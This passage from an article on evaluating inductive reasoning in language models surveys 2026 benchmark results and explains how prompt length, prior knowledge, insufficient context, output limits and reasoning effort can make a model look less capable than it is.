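| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 28% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 102 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5 solve about five times as many hard tasks as o3-mini, the strongest model in InductionBench, so the low scores in InductionBench are a poor guide to what later models can do. The leaderboard does not show the current limit, because it lists no Claude models and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.4 Mini.

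Models still struggled with induction in other tests from 2026. In *CL-bench* (2026), where models had to learn from material in the prompt, they solved about 6% fewer tasks when they had to discover a law than when the material stated it. GPT-5.1 solved only 16.8% of the tasks based on observational data. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) used text games in which an agent infers hidden rules from demonstrations and then acts on them. The models showed some ability to infer rules, but it varied widely between tasks. Prompting methods designed for induction helped with rules about attributes but not reliably with rules about procedures.

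### Finding a rule and applying it

A model can fail an induction test either by not finding the rule or by misapplying it. Zheng and colleagues found that carrying out a long sequence of actions made their games harder, apart from any difficulty in finding the rule. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) isolates finding the rule by asking models only to identify features of a language from examples, and concludes that this step is hard on its own. The paper suggests pairing such a test with one that states the rule and asks the model to use it, so that failure on only one of them would show which step the model has trouble with.

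*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) reports results for the second step. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-32B and a DeepSeek model received exactly the rules they needed and answered 74% to 90% of the questions correctly. Their errors can't come from failing to find the rules. Accuracy was lower when the prompt contained 100 rules, most of them irrelevant, and lower still with 1,000.

### Information that the model overlooks, overrides or still lacks

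A long prompt can cause errors even when it contains everything needed. When Goyal and Ray gave their models the full history of events, Llama answered 71% of the questions correctly and Qwen 91%, for an average error of 0.19. Giving the models only the relevant event cut the average error to 0.08, less than half as much. A tester who tried only the full history would have blamed the models' reasoning, when most of the errors came from trouble finding the relevant event.

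Extra text does not always lower a model's score. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 87.5% when given all the relevant documents, about six per question, and 87.4% when given only the marked ones.

A model may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the prompt. Goyal and Ray avoided this problem by using random codes, which the models could not have known beforehand. The problem is harder to rule out with natural material. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* notes that models relied on what they already knew about a language whenever they recognized it. Otherwise, they defaulted to the pattern most common among the world's languages instead of working out the answer from the examples. In CL-bench, GPT-5.2 often violated constraints stated explicitly in the prompt, although losing track of a long text could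 also explain this.

A tester can separate these explanations by changing a fact in the document. Suppose the document gives a false birthday for a real politician, and the model answers with the real one. If the model gives the document's date when the politician is invented, it can read the document, and its prior knowledge probably caused the first error.

Finally, a document that looks sufficient may not determine the answer. In *CNEO-BENCH*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied new Chinese expressions such as "886", which sounds like "bye-bye" when read aloud in Mandarin. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define 1,058 of these expressions. When given one sentence showing the expression in use, the models defined 37% to 50% of them correctly. With three sentences, they defined 53% to 67% correctly.

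The quick recovery does not show that the models' weights already held the definitions, because a reader who has never seen "886" can work out its meaning from "See you tomorrow, 886". Zhao and colleagues interpret the recovery differently, as a sign that the models already had the knowledge and needed context to activate it. The failures that remained after three sentences do not show a lack of ability either, since a natural sentence such as "He just wrote 886" reveals almost nothing about the meaning. Researchers could test whether the sentences were sufficient by asking people who do not know the expressions to define them from the same sentences. The models also had to answer without written reasoning, which might have helped them compare the sentences.

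### Why a remaining error is evidence but not proof

Supplying information will not correct an error if the model lacks the necessary ability, but the error may also remain for one of the other reasons when the model has that ability. Suppose a model with the ability fails 30% of the time with the evidence in the prompt, while a model without it always fails. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Ten independent failures would multiply them by about 170,000, but failures on the same kind of prompt are seldom independent. If all ten prompts are too long for the model, the ten failures may provide little more evidence than one.

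Goyal and Ray's study contains an example of such a shared cause. They asked each model to rebuild another model's faulty notes from the original history, and counted a repair as successful if it restored at least 90% of the accuracy the model had with its own notes. Qwen succeeded for 34 of the 48 histories and Llama for none. Llama had all the information available, but every one of its attempts reached the output length limit before it finished. A higher limit might have changed the result, so the 48 failures are not strong evidence of a capability gap.

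GPT-5 Mini's score on the hardest SLR-Bench tasks rose from 8% at low reasoning effort to 44% at high effort, although the examples in the prompt were the same. A researcher who tested only the low setting could have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to solve many of these tasks.

But more reasoning does not always help. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) cites a finding by Jin and colleagues that a written chain of thought can make models worse at induction. In *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026), models working on International Linguistics Olympiad puzzles often did worse when they repeatedly revised their own rules in one continuous text than when they were simply given the puzzle. The paper suggests that putting an insight into words loses details, and that drafts and corrections in the same prompt distract the model. A low score after step-by-step work may therefore be due more to the procedure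 than to the model.
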